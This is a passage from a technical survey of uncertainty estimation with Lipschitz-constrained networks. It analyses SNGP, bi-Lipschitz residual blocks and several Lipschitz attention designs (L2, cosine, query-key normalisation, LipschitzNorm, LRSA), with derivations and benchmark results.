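where $p_i$ is the predicted probability for training example $i$ and $\tau$ is a constant from the prior. One pass through the data at the end of training is enough to compute it. The variance at a new input is $v(x) = \phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi$. It is low if many training examples have similar features and high if few do.

The variance then shrinks the logits $z$:

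$$p(y \mid x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v(x)/8}}\right).$$

A two-class model has a logit gap that gives a confidence of 0.982 at zero variance. Its confidence falls to 0.967 at a variance of 1, 0.858 at 10 and 0.653 at 100. The predicted class stays the same because every logit has the same divisor.

The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ gives confidently classified examples little weight in the precision matrix. It is 0.25 for an example at probability 0.5 but only 0.0001 at 0.9999, so 50,000 examples at 0.9999 have the same total weight as 20 at 0.5. If training drives probabilities towards 1, the matrix contains little information about where the data lie, and the variance may stay high even on familiar inputs. SNGP's training loss penalizes large $\beta_k$, which discourages such extreme probabilities.

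### What residual blocks guarantee

For the hidden layers, Liu and colleagues rely on a property of residual connections. Let a block compute $f(x) = x + g(x)$, where the branch $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $a < 1$. The triangle inequality gives

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\| \ge \|x - x'\| - \|g(x) - g(x')\| \ge (1-a)\,\|x - x'\|,$$

and the upper factor is the familiar $1 + a$. Over $N$ blocks the factors multiply:

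$$(1-a)^N \|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+a)^N \|x - x'\|.$$

The lower factor cannot be improved in general, because the branch $g(x) = -ax$ attains it. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) give the factor as $1/(1+a)$ in an appendix to *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, but this branch is a counterexample.

The guarantee is very weak for realistic networks. With $a = 0.95$ and 12 blocks, the network may multiply a distance by anything between about $2 \times 10^{-16}$ and 3,000. The lower figure is close to the relative rounding error of double-precision arithmetic, so a computer could hardly distinguish that much shrinkage from total collapse. With $a = 0.1$ the range is a useful 0.28 to 3.1, but each block then does little more than copy its input. Liu and colleagues warn that a strict constraint pushes the network towards the identity map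 and hurts its accuracy.

In practice, the guarantee usually doesn't apply. Smith and colleagues report that earlier methods typically set the limit on each layer's spectral norm between 3 and 6, because this worked better than a limit below 1. The factor $1 - a$ is then negative, so the lower bound is trivial.

Liu and colleagues count Transformers among the networks built from residual blocks, but the derivation assumes that nothing follows the residual addition. Ye and colleagues apply LayerNorm after it. LayerNorm subtracts each token's mean, so it maps two vectors that differ by the same amount in every entry to the same output. It therefore has no positive lower Lipschitz bound, regardless of the attention layer.

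### Confidence under an upper bound alone

An upper Lipschitz bound does limit confidence, and the limit is easy to work out. Suppose the map from input to logits has a Lipschitz constant of $L$. The gap between two logits is the inner product of the logit vector with a vector containing one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros, which has length $\sqrt{2}$. Moving the input by a distance $d$ therefore changes the gap by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\,d$. At the decision boundary the gap is zero, so at distance $d$ from it

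$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sqrt{2}\,L\,d}}.$$

This holds for two classes, and additional classes can only lower the top class's probability. The limit is 0.54 when $L d = 0.1$, 0.80 when $L d = 1$ and 0.999 when $L d = 5$. A Lipschitz classifier must therefore have low confidence near a decision boundary, but its confidence may be close to 1 further away.

For images, the distance needed to reach high confidence is small. A CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing each by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 moves the image a distance of 5.5. Even with $L = 1$, a model can go from complete indecision to a confidence of 0.9996 over that distance. With the twelve-layer product bound of 4,096, a distance of 0.0012 allows a confidence of 0.999.

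The bound also applies equally to right and wrong answers, so making $L$ small enough to affect confidence lowers it on both. This would help an overconfident model but make a well-calibrated one underconfident. The formula doesn't include an input's distance from the training data, which should distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

Ye and colleagues also argue that constraining each block limits the size of the network's output and so reduces confidence. This works only if the constraint extends to the final layer. If the hidden layers' output shrinks tenfold, the last layer can restore the old logits with weights ten times as large. Once the network classifies its training examples correctly, increasing these weights further lowers the cross-entropy loss.

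A finite Lipschitz constant does not by itself keep confidence low far from the data, as ReLU networks show. Their hidden units output $\max(0, u)$, so the network consists of finitely many linear pieces and is Lipschitz. A straight line outwards from the origin eventually stays within one piece, where every logit changes at a constant rate. If one logit rises faster than the rest, its lead grows without limit and the confidence tends to 1. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that this happens in almost every direction, under a mild condition that rules out ties.

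The smallest example has a single input $x$ and two logits, $\max(0, x)$ and $\max(0, -x)$. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. If the training data lie between −2 and 2, the model's confidence is 0.88 at the edge of the data and 0.99995 at $x = 10$.

Preserving distances in the hidden layers does not by itself reduce overconfidence. The identity map preserves every distance, yet logistic regression on top of it still gives probabilities close to 0 or 1 far from the data. A lower bound on how much the layers can shrink distances can even increase overconfidence, because it keeps the hidden vectors of distant inputs far apart, and an ordinary output layer can turn that separation into larger logits.

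In Transformers, a final LayerNorm usually keeps the logits from growing without limit by fixing the length of the hidden vector, but the limit can be high. A hidden vector with 768 entries has length 27.7, as computed earlier, so two classes whose output weights differ by a vector of length 1 can have logits 27.7 apart. That gap corresponds to a confidence that rounds to 1 at eleven decimal places.

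SNGP's output layer bounds the logits for any network. Its features are cosines, so no logit can exceed $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\|\beta_k\|$ however far the hidden vector is from the training data, and a high variance reduces the logit further. In an exact Gaussian process, the logits also return to zero far from the data. SNGP's random features only approximate this, and Liu and colleagues observed small periodic ripples in a one-dimensional test. However, the layer's output depends only on the hidden vector, so if the hidden layers map an unfamiliar input to the same vector as a familiar one, it gets the familiar one's low variance.

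### Which part does the work

Liu and colleagues tested the two parts of SNGP separately on Wide ResNets, a type of convolutional network. They trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, as the unfamiliar data. They also tried the Gaussian process layer with a gradient penalty, which penalizes gradients that are too large or too small. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

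| Hidden layers | Output layer | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | SVHN AUROC, CIFAR-10 | SVHN AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Ordinary | 0.028 | 0.107 | 94.6% | 79.9% |
| Spectral normalisation | Ordinary | 0.027 | 0.111 | 94.5% | 79.8% |
| Unconstrained | Gaussian process | 0.017 | 0.034 | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Spectral normalisation (SNGP) | Gaussian process | 0.017 | 0.030 | 96.0% | 84.6% |
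| Gradient penalty | Gaussian process | 0.027 | 0.112 | 93.9% | 77.7% |

Spectral normalisation with an ordinary output layer is the closest test here of whether bounded sensitivity alone reduces overconfidence, and it changed almost nothing. Nearly all the improvement came from replacing the output layer. Adding spectral normalisation to the replacement made differences about as small as the variation between training runs, and adding the gradient penalty eliminated the gain. Spectral normalisation may have had little effect because its limit was loose, as Liu and colleagues tune the limit to the data.

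Some of the output layer's advantage may come from fitting its amplitude $\sigma$ rather than from its use of distance. Liu and colleagues fit $\sigma$ by minimising NLL on a small held-out dataset. They note that it rescales the logits much as temperature scaling does, a standard correction that divides all logits by one fitted number. The table does not include an ordinary network with temperature scaling, so it cannot show how much of the lower ECE comes from fitting $\sigma$.

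Results on other data were more mixed. On ImageNet, spectral normalisation alone raised ECE from 0.032 to 0.079 on clean images and lowered it from 0.103 to 0.074 on corrupted ones. This pattern would appear if the network had become less confident on all inputs, but ECE alone is not enough to confirm that. On bacterial DNA sequences, spectral normalisation cut ECE from 0.049 to 0.025, more than the Gaussian process layer did, and the two together reached 0.019. The combination also did best among the single models on BERT.

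The toy data give the clearest support for constraining the hidden layers. When a 12-layer network had only the Gaussian process layer, its uncertainty largely followed the decision boundary. When spectral normalisation was added, its uncertainty grew with distance from the data, much as in an exact Gaussian process.

Kristiadi and colleagues (2020), as summarized by Gillis and Trappenberg, measurably reduced the overconfidence of ReLU networks by treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain. This is another sign that the output layer matters most. Such methods can be applied to a trained network without changing its hidden layers.

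### Do networks preserve distances, and do they need to?

Smith and colleagues proved that no function from a higher-dimensional space to a lower-dimensional one is bi-Lipschitz. This applies to practically every image classifier, since these networks reduce the dimension of the image as they process it. At any point, a function that reduces dimension has directions in which its output does not change to first order. Many small steps of length $\epsilon$ in these directions, without doubling back, can cover a total distance $C$. Each step changes the output by about $\epsilon^2$, so the total change is only about $C\epsilon$, which approaches zero as the steps get smaller.

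Smith and colleagues then looked at the frequencies in an image to explain why the methods work anyway. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. When a network downsamples an image, the coarser grid can still represent the low frequencies. They proved that a residual block keeps low-frequency differences between images from vanishing, provided that its branch is a contraction and low frequencies dominate the difference.

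Their experiments on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, supported the conclusion better than the assumptions. Low frequencies dominated in 86% of the inputs, but only in 18% to 54% of cases further inside the network. Even so, when spectral normalisation kept the branches' constants below 1, every pair of images passed the test for low-frequency preservation. With looser limits of 3 to 9, 85% to 100% of pairs passed, depending on the block, and about as many (86% to 100%) passed in networks without any spectral normalisation.

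That last result weakens the case for SNGP, because it suggests that spectral normalisation at the usual settings has little effect on whether the network preserves distances. However, the test compared images from the same dataset, whereas feature collapse concerns distances between familiar and unfamiliar images. Passing the test also shows only that a single block does not erase a difference, which could still shrink greatly over many blocks. Smith and colleagues were also able to produce collapse deliberately, by changing an image step by step in directions that barely affect its representation. Filtering out high frequencies after every block prevented this for low-frequency changes, but greatly reduced accuracy.

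Liu and colleagues accepted the theorem in 2022, writing that strict preservation is "both impossible and likely undesirable". They aimed instead for approximate preservation, which they note is possible even after a large reduction in dimension. This is consistent with the theorem because the theorem concerns all possible inputs. A network might still preserve distances among the limited set of inputs that occur in practice, though unfamiliar inputs are the least certain to belong to that set.

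It also matters which distance the network preserves. Liu and colleagues give the example of adding "not" to a sentence, which barely changes its words but reverses its meaning. They suggest adding data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its data to teach it which changes to ignore. With an augmentation method called AugMix, the ECE of the Gaussian process network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 0.100 to 0.028, partly because its accuracy rose. Adding spectral normalisation lowered the ECE further, to 0.026.

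Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared SNGP with several relatives that also need only one network and one pass per input:

- DUQ (Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification) learns a centre for each class in the hidden space and takes the distance to the nearest centre as its uncertainty. It uses the gradient penalty.
- DDU (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty) uses spectral normalisation and fits a mixture of Gaussians to the hidden vectors of the training data. Inputs in sparse regions count as uncertain.

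They left out DUE (Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation) because it is very similar to SNGP. Both combine spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process, but DUE summarises the training data with a set of representative points instead of using random features.

They tested the methods on corrupted CIFAR images to measure how well each method's uncertainty separated wrong predictions from right ones. They call this calibration, but it concerns only the ranking of predictions. On CIFAR-10, deep ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, had the highest AUROC at 85.0%, followed by SNGP at 83.3%, an ordinary network's softmax output at 78.2%, DUQ at 77.3% and DDU at 67.3%. On CIFAR-100, DUQ did not train successfully, and the other four finished in the same order.

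SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalisation, so that method cannot explain the 16-point gap between them. Postels and colleagues attribute SNGP's advantage to its use of predicted probabilities to measure uncertainty, whereas DDU uses only the hidden vector's position. They also varied the strength of the constraints on rotated handwritten digits and found no reliable benefit from stronger ones. DUQ's results tended to be worse with stronger regularisation (correlation −0.83).

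They conclude that SNGP is the only one of these methods that consistently beats the softmax output. But in one of their tests, where networks labeled every pixel in simulated driving scenes with changing light and rain, SNGP scored 85.3% and the softmax output 85.4%.

Liu and colleagues partly answer such tests. They regard distance from the decision boundary as the right measure for ambiguous but familiar inputs, and distance from the training data when the data may shift. SNGP uses both, through its logits and its variance. Gillis and Trappenberg still ranked it among the strongest single-network methods in 2026, but they repeated the warning that such methods are sensitive to architecture and training.

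Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, went further and dropped the Lipschitz constraint on the hidden layers. Their method, DDAR, learns 64 or 256 reference vectors called prototypes and describes each input by the cosine similarity between its hidden vector and each prototype. An output layer like DUQ's then measures the distance from this description to each class centre. Two extra loss terms are meant to keep the prototypes apart and stop the network from relying on just one.

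The DDAR paper's theoretical case against the constraint is weak. It cites a theorem that the outputs of a function with a small Lipschitz constant cluster tightly around their mean when the inputs are Gaussian, and concludes that small constants cause feature collapse. But halving every output halves both the constant and the distances between outputs, so familiar and unfamiliar inputs remain as distinguishable as before. DDAR also discards information because its cosines ignore length, so it describes a hidden vector and twice that vector identically.

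The results suggest that a method can compete without the constraint. With 256 prototypes, DDAR separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 94.9%, and CIFAR-100 from SVHN with 82.9%. These scores are slightly higher than those Zhang and colleagues list for SNGP (94.0% and 82.1%), but lower than those Liu and colleagues had reported for SNGP on the same pairs of datasets (96.0% and 84.6%).

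## Replacing or rescaling the attention score

Spectral normalisation, which SNGP applies to its hidden layers, cannot make dot-product attention Lipschitz. In the one-dimensional example, capping the weights caps $a$, but the derivative contains $a$ times the variance of the tokens, which has no limit. The score itself has to change. L2 attention replaces the inner product with a distance, cosine attention compares only the directions of vectors, and LipschitzNorm divides the scores by a number computed from the input. These methods were designed to make networks invertible or training stable, not to improve calibration.

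### L2 attention

Kim and colleagues score a pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(-\|q_i - k_j\|^2/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(-\|q_i - k_l\|^2/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

Expanding the square shows how close this is to the standard score:

$$-\|q_i - k_j\|^2 = 2\,q_i \cdot k_j - \|k_j\|^2 - \|q_i\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. L2 attention is therefore dot-product attention with doubled scores and a penalty on long keys. It takes only slightly longer to compute. In a five-layer model, one pass through the training data took 115 seconds with L2 attention and 110 seconds with dot-product attention.

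The penalty alone does not make the layer Lipschitz. Kim and colleagues prove that L2 attention still has no Lipschitz constant if the query and key matrices differ and the key matrix has full rank. For a small example, let each token be a single number, with a query weight of 2, a key weight of 1 and $d_k = 1$. Take the tokens $t$ and $3t$. The first token's query is $2t$ and the two keys are $t$ and $3t$, both at distance $t$ from it. It therefore splits its attention equally, however far apart the tokens are, and

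$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_2} = \tfrac12 - t^2,$$

which is −99.5 at $t = 10$ and about −10,000 at $t = 100$. This condition is easy to miss. A tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), *Lipschitz Thinking*, gives the distance score with separate query and key matrices and describes it as Lipschitz.

Kim and colleagues solve the problem by tying the weights, so that $W_Q = W_K$. A token's query then equals its own key, and its score with itself is zero, the highest score possible. Return to the tokens $(0, s, -s)$, with a shared weight of 1. The first token's scores are $0$, $-s^2$ and $-s^2$, and the derivative of its output with respect to its own value is

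$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1} = P_{11} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}_1 = \frac{1 + 4s^2 e^{-s^2}}{1 + 2e^{-s^2}}.$$

With dot-product attention, the variance was $2s^2/3$. Here a factor of $e^{-s^2}$ multiplies $s^2$, because distant tokens lose attention weight faster than their squared distance grows. The derivative peaks at about 1.65 near $s = 1.35$ and then falls back towards 1. At $s = 100$ it is 1 to thousands of decimal places, compared with 6,667 for the dot product.

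The same competition between distance and weight limits the Jacobian for any number of tokens. Write $y_i = W_Q^\top x_i / d_k^{1/4}$ for the scaled query of token $i$. Kim and colleagues show that

$$\sum_j P_{ij}\,\|y_j - y_i\|^2 \le c_n, \qquad \text{where } c_n e^{c_n + 1} = n - 1.$$

The sum reaches this limit when all the other tokens are at the same squared distance, $1 + c_n$. The limit grows more slowly than the logarithm of $n$, from 0.46 for three tokens to 3.1 for 196 and 10.5 for a million.

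### The extra linear map and the bounds

The limit $c_n$ applies only to the parts of the tokens that affect the scores. A head computes its scores from $d_k$ numbers per token, usually far fewer than the token contains. Suppose each token has two coordinates and the score uses only the first. With the tokens $(0, 0)$, $(1, s)$ and $(-1, -s)$, the attention weights do not depend on $s$. But nudging the first coordinate of the first token shifts weight between the other two, and the second coordinate of the output then changes at a rate of about $0.85s$, which grows without limit as $s$ increases.

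Kim and colleagues therefore multiply each head's output by $A = W_Q W_Q^\top/\sqrt{d_k}$, which removes every part of a token that has no effect on the scores. The value matrix that comes next cannot restore what $A$ has removed, although they expect little harm because that matrix is learned freely. A head's queries, keys and values are all linear functions of the same $d_k$ numbers per token, whereas a standard head can use one set of features to choose which tokens to attend to and pass on a different set.

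With tied weights and the extra map, the full layer $F$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip}_2(F) \le \sqrt{\frac{n}{d_k}}\,(4c_n + 1)\Big(\sum_h \|W_Q^h\|^2\,\|W_V^h\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\|W_O\|,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $W_O$ is the matrix that mixes their outputs. This bound grows as $\sqrt{n}\log n$. Kim and colleagues also measure distance by the infinity norm, the largest change in any single entry. In that norm the bound is

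$$\mathrm{Lip}_\infty(F) \le \Big(4c_n + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\Big)\,N_Q\,N_V\,N_O,$$

which grows only as $\log n$. The infinity norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any of its rows. $N_O$ is this norm for $W_O^\top$, $N_V$ is the largest such norm of $W_V^\top$ in any head, and $N_Q$ is the largest product, in any head, of the norms of $W_Q$ and $W_Q^\top$. Vuckovic, Baratin and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *A Mathematical Theory of Attention*, treat tokens as interacting particles, and Kim and colleagues credit them with a bound of order $\sqrt{D\log n}$ for L2 attention in the 1-norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Here $D$ is the number of entries per token.

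The bounds for L2 attention, unlike those for dot-product attention, do not depend on the token length $R$. For a single head with 196 tokens and $\|A\|$, $\|W_V\|$ and $\|W_O\|$ all equal to 1, the Euclidean bound for L2 attention is about 189 at any token length. The dot-product bound from the proof by Castin and colleagues rises from 34 to 2,431 as $R^2$ goes from 1 to 100. L2 attention therefore has the better bound only for long tokens. Its bounds also hold for masked attention, provided each token can attend to itself.

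To check how tight the bounds are, Kim and colleagues searched for inputs with the largest possible Jacobian, using sequences of 100 to 1,000 one-dimensional tokens. In the infinity norm, the largest values they found stayed below the bound but grew at nearly the same logarithmic rate. In the Euclidean norm, the values seemed to grow like $\log n$, which suggests that the bound's factor of $\sqrt{n}$ may be unnecessary. But the search was less reliable in this norm and may have missed the worst inputs.

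### What L2 attention costs a language model

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of each restriction by training small Transformers to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, changing one thing at a time. Replacing the dot product with the distance score, without tying the weights, gave a very similar test NLL. Tying the weights made it slightly worse. They then divided the layer by its infinity-norm bound, which makes the layer a contraction and the residual connection around it invertible. This worsened the NLL more at the same depth, though extra layers made up for much of the difference.

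Widening the shared matrix to restore the original number of parameters did not help, so the loss from tying does not come from having fewer parameters. It probably comes from limits on which attention patterns are possible. A token's score with itself is always the highest, so it can never give another token more weight than it gives itself. The score between tokens $i$ and $j$ is also the same in both directions. A tied L2 head therefore cannot look up one particular earlier character and ignore the current one, as a standard head can.

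Another test used a fixed learning rate. Dot-product Transformers usually need warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training. The table gives each model's best test NLL during training.

| Layers | Dot-product | L2, tied weights | L2, divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | training failed | 1.008 | 1.060 |
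| 18 | training failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Dot-product attention failed to train beyond 10 layers. Both L2 versions trained stably up to 18 layers, the deepest model that fitted on one graphics processor. The three designs' best scores across all depths were close, at 1.017, 1.008 and 1.029.

This is good evidence that L2 attention with tied weights trains more stably, but weaker evidence that the Lipschitz property is the reason. The comparison leaves out L2 attention with untied weights, which has the same penalty on long keys but is not Lipschitz. If that version had also trained to 18 layers, the penalty would be the better explanation.

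Dividing by the bound shrinks attention's contribution more than a contraction requires, because the bound is a worst case. If a layer's true constant is a fifth of its bound, the contribution becomes five times smaller than necessary. Each block then changes its input only slightly, which fits the finding that the two-layer model degraded most.

### Cosine attention

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, keep the inner product but normalise the vectors. They object to L2 attention because tying the weights limits what the layer can express. Their scaled cosine similarity attention leaves the query and key matrices separate and divides every query, key and value by approximately its own length:

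$$\hat q_i = \frac{q_i}{\sqrt{\|q_i\|^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \hat k_j = \frac{k_j}{\sqrt{\|k_j\|^2 + \epsilon}}, \qquad \hat v_j = \frac{v_j}{\sqrt{\|v_j\|^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

The output is

$$o_i = \nu \sum_j P_{ij}\,\hat v_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\tau\,\hat q_i \cdot \hat k_j)}{\sum_l \exp(\tau\,\hat q_i \cdot \hat k_l)},$$

where $\tau$ and $\nu$ are fixed or learned numbers. Qi and colleagues set $\tau$ to 12 in their experiments, so scores lie between −12 and 12. One token can then receive up to 26 billion times the weight of another, which means that attention can still focus almost entirely on a single token.

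The guarantee requires the smoothing constant $\epsilon$. As in LayerNorm, it limits the slope near zero to $1/\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so the layer is Lipschitz, but its Lipschitz constant can be large. An $\epsilon$ of $10^{-6}$ allows a slope of 1,000.

For $n$ tokens, Qi and colleagues derive the bound

$$\mathrm{Lip}_2 \le \frac{2\nu}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}\Big(n(n-1)\,\tau\,\|W_K\| + (n-1)\,\tau\,\|W_Q\| + n\,\|W_V\|\Big).$$

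With 196 tokens, $\tau = 12$ and everything else equal to 1, this is about 922,000. A more careful argument gives a far lower figure. With $\nu = 1$, a small change in the input changes the output for token $i$ by

$$do_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,d\hat v_j + \tau \sum_j P_{ij}\,(\hat v_j - o_i)\,\big(d\hat q_i \cdot \hat k_j + \hat q_i \cdot d\hat k_j\big).$$

The normalised vectors have length at most 1, so the variance of the values under the attention weights is also at most 1. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each sum, and then adding up over the tokens, gives

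$$\mathrm{Lip}_2 \le \frac{\nu}{\sqrt{\epsilon}}\Big(\sqrt{n}\,\|W_V\| + \tau\,\|W_Q\| + \tau\sqrt{n}\,\|W_K\|\Big),$$

which is 194 in the same case. The published bound is thus thousands of times too high, and a designer who divided the layer by it would remove nearly all of attention's contribution.

Cosine attention also loses information about the length of token vectors. If the queries, keys and values are much longer than $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, doubling every token vector barely changes the output. This is a drawback for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because an input could differ from the training data mainly in the length of its token vectors. The residual connection still passes on the original lengths.

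Qi and colleagues tested the layer in an image classifier trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs without warm-up. Training diverged with dot-product attention, but reached an accuracy of 81.3% with L2 attention and 81.6% with cosine attention. The 0.3-point gap between the two Lipschitz layers is too small to matter much, since adding warm-up changed the accuracy by 0.4 points. The divergence is also weaker evidence against dot-product attention than it seems, because this network had no LayerNorm, which limits the length of the token vectors that reach attention in an ordinary Transformer.

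### Query-key normalisation in large models

Many large language models, including the open-weight models Gemma 3 from Google and Qwen3 from Alibaba, now use a related technique called query-key normalisation. They divide each query and key by the root mean square of its entries and multiply by a learned scale, but they do not normalise the values. For queries and keys with 128 entries and scales of 1, this keeps every score between about −11.3 and 11.3, similar to the range in LipsFormer. Scores cannot grow without limit during training unless the learned scales also grow.

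Limiting the scores does not make the layer Lipschitz. The values can still be arbitrarily large, so a small shift in attention can change the output by any amount. In the example $(0, s, -s)$, with $\tau = 1$ and only the queries and keys normalised,

$$\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_1} = \frac13 + \frac{2}{3\sqrt{\epsilon}}\cdot\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + \epsilon}}.$$

For large $s$ this grows in proportion to $s$, which is slower than the plain dot product's $s^2$ but still unbounded.

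Query-key normalisation can even increase sensitivity on bounded inputs, because it magnifies queries that are close to zero. With $s = 27.7$, the length of a token vector in GPT-2, the derivative is about 512 for the plain dot product and about 18,500 for the normalised version with $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. The higher figure applies only when the query is within about a thousandth of zero, which may be rare for real inputs. Still, the bounded scores in a model with query-key normalisation are not enough to call it Lipschitz-constrained.

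### LipschitzNorm

Instead of normalising each vector separately, Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, divide all of a head's scores by a single number $c(X)$, which depends on the input. They start from a bound on the derivative of attention with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs:

$$\|D\mathrm{Att}\| \le \|P\|_F + \sqrt{2}\,\cdot\,(\text{longest input vector})\,\cdot\,(\text{rate of change of the scores}).$$

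The Frobenius norm $\|P\|_F$, the square root of the sum of squared attention weights, is at most $\sqrt{m}$. The other term causes the trouble, because it grows with the length of the inputs. Their theorem requires three conditions to hold for every input, for some fixed number $\alpha$:

- No raw score exceeds $\alpha$ times the divisor.
- The length of the longest input vector, times the rate at which the raw scores can change, is at most $\alpha$ times the divisor.
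- The length of the longest input vector, times the rate at which the divisor can change, times the size of the raw scores, is at most $\alpha$ times the square of the divisor.

Attention then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $e^\alpha\sqrt{m/n} + \alpha\sqrt{8}$.

The simplest case shows how the lengths cancel. Suppose that the queries are fixed parameters, collected in a matrix $Q$, so that the raw scores $Q^\top X$ are linear in the input. They change at a rate of at most $\|Q\|_F$. Dasoulas and colleagues choose the divisor $c(X) = \|Q\|_F \max_j\|x_j\|$, and the troublesome product becomes

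$$\max_j\|x_j\| \cdot \frac{\|Q\|_F}{\|Q\|_F\,\max_j\|x_j\|} = 1.$$

The divisor also changes with the input, so the quotient rule adds another term. That term is at most 1 for the same reason. All the conditions hold with $\alpha = 1$, and the bound is $e\sqrt{m/n} + \sqrt{8}$.

One step in the proof is wrong, but the theorem still holds. Dasoulas and colleagues state that the squared distance between an input vector and a weighted average of the inputs is at most twice the largest squared length of an input. It can be nearly four times the largest squared length, for instance if almost all the weight is on a vector pointing the opposite way. The proof needs only the weighted average of these squared distances, which is a variance and never exceeds the largest squared length. Using this bound would also remove the factor of $\sqrt{2}$.

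In a Transformer the queries depend on the input as well, so the raw score is quadratic. The divisor becomes

$$c = \max\{uv,\; uw,\; vw\}, \qquad u = \|Q\|_F, \quad v = \max_j\|k_j\|, \quad w = \max_j\|v_j\|.$$

The resulting bound is $e^{\sqrt3} + 2\sqrt6$, or about 10.6, for any number of tokens. It applies when the queries, keys and values are the inputs, so bounding the whole layer also requires multiplying by the norms of the matrices that produce them.

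The normalisation keeps the layer's bound from growing with sequence length, a large apparent advantage over L2 and cosine attention, but it also removes most of the layer's ability to favour some tokens over others. The quantity $u$ combines the lengths of all the queries, so it grows with their number. If 196 queries have equal length, $u$ is 14 times that length, and every normalised score lies between −1/14 and 1/14. No token can then receive more than about 1.15 times the weight of another, so each output is close to a plain average of the values. One unusually long key or value also raises the divisor for the whole input and flattens attention further.

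The method makes more sense for graph networks, the application Dasoulas and colleagues had in mind. In a graph attention network, each node attends only to its neighbours, of which there are often only a few, and the scores are linear. With four neighbours and scores between −1 and 1, one neighbour can still receive 71% of the weight.

Without normalisation, the gradients in a 20-layer graph attention network reached about $10^8$ during training on Cora, a citation network of research papers. LipschitzNorm kept them stable. In 30-layer networks it raised accuracy on Cora from 29.5% to 69.3%, while residual connections alone gave 63.5%. Depth itself helped little, as an ordinary two-layer network reached 82.3% in a related test on Cora. It helped more when the researchers removed the features of all unlabelled nodes, so that information had to travel further through the graph. On PubMed,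 another citation network, the best ordinary model then had four layers and reached 63.1% accuracy, while the best model with LipschitzNorm had 15 layers and reached 73.3%.

### The lower bound is still missing

For each score, the table gives the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token when the tokens are $(0, s, -s)$. All weights are 1, as are $\tau$, $\nu$ and $\epsilon$.

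| Score | $s = 1$ | $s = 10$ | $s = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1.00 | 67 | 6,667 |
| L2, tied weights | 1.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cosine, queries and keys only | 0.80 | 7.0 | 67 |
| Cosine, values as well | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| LipschitzNorm | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Small derivatives here do not guarantee a useful bound for a whole network. Such a bound can certify predictions. If the winning logit leads by a margin $M$ and the network's Lipschitz constant is at most $L$, no change to the input smaller than $M/(\sqrt2 L)$ can alter the predicted class. Overestimating $L$ by some factor shrinks this certified radius by the same factor. Brau and colleagues know of no Transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider Lipschitz attention better suited to stabilising training than to certification.

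None of the three designs prevents collapse either. In the earlier example, dot-product attention shrank the distance between the inputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1.01, 0.99)$ a hundredfold. L2 attention with tied weights shrinks it about 5,000-fold, because the distance scores of two nearly equal tokens are even closer together than their inner products. L2 attention preserves distances better when tokens are far apart, since each token then attends mostly to itself. For $(10, 12)$ and $(11, 12)$, whose dot-product outputs were almost identical, the L2 outputs are 1.25 apart, slightly further than the inputs.

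A lower bound therefore has to come from the residual connection, which requires attention to be a contraction. L2 attention is not a contraction in general, since its derivative is 1.65 in the three-token example. Dividing it by a valid upper bound makes it a contraction, but with the drawback seen in the Penn Treebank results. LRSA, the attention layer in LRFormer, also rescales L2 attention.

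## The LRFormer attention layer and its guarantee

LRSA, the attention layer in LRFormer, divides the squared-distance score of L2 attention by a number computed from the input, as LipschitzNorm does. Ye, Ma and Cao (2023) introduced the design in a workshop paper, *Uncertainty Estimation in Deterministic Vision Transformer*, and claimed that the attention is both contractive and bi-Lipschitz "with theoretical guarantees". The published proof does not establish this, but the layer does have the weaker property of a finite Lipschitz constant if the query and key weights are tied.

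### Building the score

LRSA starts from the same queries, keys and values as any attention head. For each pair of tokens it takes the squared distance between query and key, multiplies it by a fixed number $-\alpha$, and divides by the size of the input:

$$S_{ij} = -\frac{\alpha\,\|q_i - k_j\|^2}{\|Q\|_F\,\max_l \|x_l\|}.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|Q\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the queries' squared lengths, and the other factor is the length of the longest token. The softmax and the averaging of the values work as in any other head. Ye and colleagues describe the numerator as a distance in a Banach space, a complete vector space with a norm. Here the norm is Euclidean, so the numerator is the L2 score of Kim and colleagues.

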